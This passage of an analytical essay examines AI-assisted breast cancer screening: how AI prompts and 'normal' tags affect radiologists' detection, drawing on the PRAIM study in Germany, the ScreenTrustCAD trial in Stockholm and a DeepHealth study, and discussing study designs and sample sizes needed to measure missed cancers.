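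The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is a less direct measure of benefit. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so finding more slow-growing cancers raises it even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Sensitivity also improved for invasive cancers alone, so extra DCIS is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

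Even with a clear overall benefit, readers could be finding fewer of the cancers that the AI missed. Suppose the AI missed a fifth of cancers. If its misses did not affect readers' sensitivity for those cancers, sensitivity for the rest would need to rise by 8.4 percentage points to raise overall sensitivity by 6.7. If sensitivity for the missed cancers fell by 32 points, sensitivity for the rest would need to rise by 16.4. The published averages are consistent with both cases. MASAI's procedure may have limited the harm, since readers first looked at the images without marks. But a cancer with a low AI score usually had only one reader, so no second reader could catch a mistake.

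A study published in *Radiology* a week after the Nottingham results reports a larger increase in detection among general radiologists. With software from DeepHealth, the 60 generalists found 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, up from 3.76, and recalled 10.4% of women, up from 9.06% (Hall 2026, *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*). The 35 breast specialists did not improve significantly, which fits the pattern that weaker readers have more to gain.

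The researchers, some of whom work for DeepHealth, had no data on interval cancers or on cancers that the radiologists missed. The study seems to have compared two periods. A conference abstract that appears to describe the same project, *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, compares August to December 2022 with September 2021 to May 2022, when the radiologists used older CAD. If it is the same project, the increase is relative to CAD, not to unaided reading. Some of the increase also came from a further check, in which breast specialists reviewed examinations that the AI had flagged and the first radiologist had not recalled. This check could not catch cancers that the AI missed.

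The same radiologists could produce both this study's result and the Nottingham one, although Pesapane presents the two as pointing in opposite directions. Taib and colleagues' 32 points concern only cancers that the AI missed, whereas the detection rate covers every cancer that the radiologists found.

### Looking for the harm in German screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the two effects. The study, called PRAIM, included 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose whether to use a viewer with AI from the company Vara. At least one radiologist used it for 260,739 of the women.

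The software tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" before anyone reads them. It also has a "safety net", an alert that appears only after a radiologist has cleared an examination the software rated highly suspicious. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS.

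A wrong "normal" tag could discourage a reader from recalling a woman, but the safety net cannot, because it appears after the reader has decided against recall. Vara's software analysed every woman's images, including those that radiologists read without the AI viewer, so the published counts allow a comparison of the same kind of software error with and without the viewer.

| Examinations tagged "normal" | With the AI viewer | Without it |
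| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsies before surgery, per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists with the AI viewer found cancers among these women at 55% of the rate without it. The rough 95% confidence interval is 31% to about 100%, so the difference is borderline statistically significant. At the rate without the viewer, they would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. One would expect such a shortfall if the tags had falsely reassured them.

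The other rows make that explanation doubtful. Falsely reassured readers should send fewer women to the consensus discussion and recall fewer of them, but these readers sent just as many and recalled slightly more. It seems more likely that fewer of the women had a detectable cancer.

The radiologists' choice of software may explain this. Eisemann and colleagues found that some radiologists looked at the tags in the worklist, read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest. The AI viewer lacked some functions that help with suspicious images, and discussing a case was easier when both readers had used the same software. A radiologist who noticed something worrying in a "normal" examination might have switched for the same reasons, which would have moved the cancer into the group without AI. The counts in the table are not adjusted for this.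 Some radiologists in that group had also seen the tag, so it was not a clean comparison group.

Even at face value, the shortfall of 16 cancers is small next to the 204 cancers that the safety net led radiologists to find in examinations they had first judged clear. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody read the examinations tagged "normal", the increase in cancer detection would fall only from 17.6% to 16.7%. But these figures include only cancers found at screening. Cancers that the software tagged as normal and both radiologists missed would appear later, as interval cancers, and the study's follow-up was too short to include them.

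### Study designs that reveal or hide the effect

A study can measure harm from missing prompts if it records the software's output for women in both groups, whether or not readers see it. Researchers can then check whether readers who see the output find fewer of the cancers the software missed than readers who don't. They also need to follow the women long enough to count interval cancers, since the comparison would otherwise omit cancers that everyone missed. Random assignment would prevent the switching that makes the German figures hard to interpret.

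Such a study would be large but feasible. If one woman in 1,000 has a cancer that the software misses, about 37,000 women in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 71% to 39%. Detecting a fall of 15 percentage points would take about 160,000 in each group. MASAI had about 53,000 in each group. If researchers ran the same software on the images of the women screened without AI, they could probably detect a fall as large as the one in Nottingham. However, the comparison would still combine the effect of a missing mark with the effect of having one reader instead of two.

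Other study designs hide the cancers missed because of wrong prompts. Comparing detection rates before and after a clinic adopts the software shows only the net effect of gains and losses, and without data on interval cancers it does not show how many cancers readers missed. Lehman and colleagues describe another common design, in which a radiologist records a decision without CAD, then immediately looks at the prompts and records a second decision. Any cancer added at the second step counts as a benefit of CAD. But if radiologists hold back at the first step because they expect prompts, as Alberdi and colleagues suggested, the first decision understates how well they read unaided, and CAD seems only to help.

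### When radiologists dismiss the AI's flags

Readers can also miss cancers by ignoring correct prompts. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm, Lunit's system was an independent third reader alongside two radiologists, and flagged women were recalled or cleared in a consensus discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) analysed these decisions. The table uses the percentages in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and its third column is the product of the first two.

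| Who flagged the woman | Recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The radiologists recalled women flagged by the AI alone about a third as often as women flagged by one radiologist, but the recalled women in the AI-only group were more than six times as likely to have cancer. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a smaller but still large gap for invasive cancer, which was found in 13% of the recalled women flagged by the AI alone and 3.07% of those flagged by one radiologist. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the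 radiologists relied less on the AI than on each other, and that this may reduce the benefit of using it.

The 4.6% recall rate does not by itself show whether radiologists dismissed women who had cancer. Of every 1,000 women flagged by the AI alone, radiologists recall 46 and find about ten cancers. Whether the low recall rate is good depends on how many of the other 954 have cancer. If none do, the radiologists were right to dismiss them all. If 1% do, the radiologists dismissed about as many cancers as they found.

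The high share of cancers among the recalled women does not settle the question either. It is an average over the 46 most suspicious cases, and the next most suspicious woman may have a far lower risk. Two radiologists had also read each of these mammograms without flagging it, and Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that the signs may have been less obvious to a person.

The radiologists' response to AI flags is better judged against their response to each other's flags. They were willing to recall women whom only one colleague had flagged, although only 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. If they dismissed AI flags on women whose risk was clearly higher than that, they held the AI to a stricter standard and missed cancers as a result. Dembrower and colleagues planned to check this by counting interval cancers among the women who were not recalled. Even then, a later cancer counts against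 the radiologists only if it appears where the AI had placed its mark and further tests could have confirmed it at the time.

The German radiologists also rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw, slightly more than half. Eisemann and colleagues could not yet tell how many of these rejections were correct. Of the 541 women recalled after radiologists accepted an alert, 204 had cancer, but the rate may not be similar among women whose alerts were rejected, because their mammograms may have looked much less suspicious.
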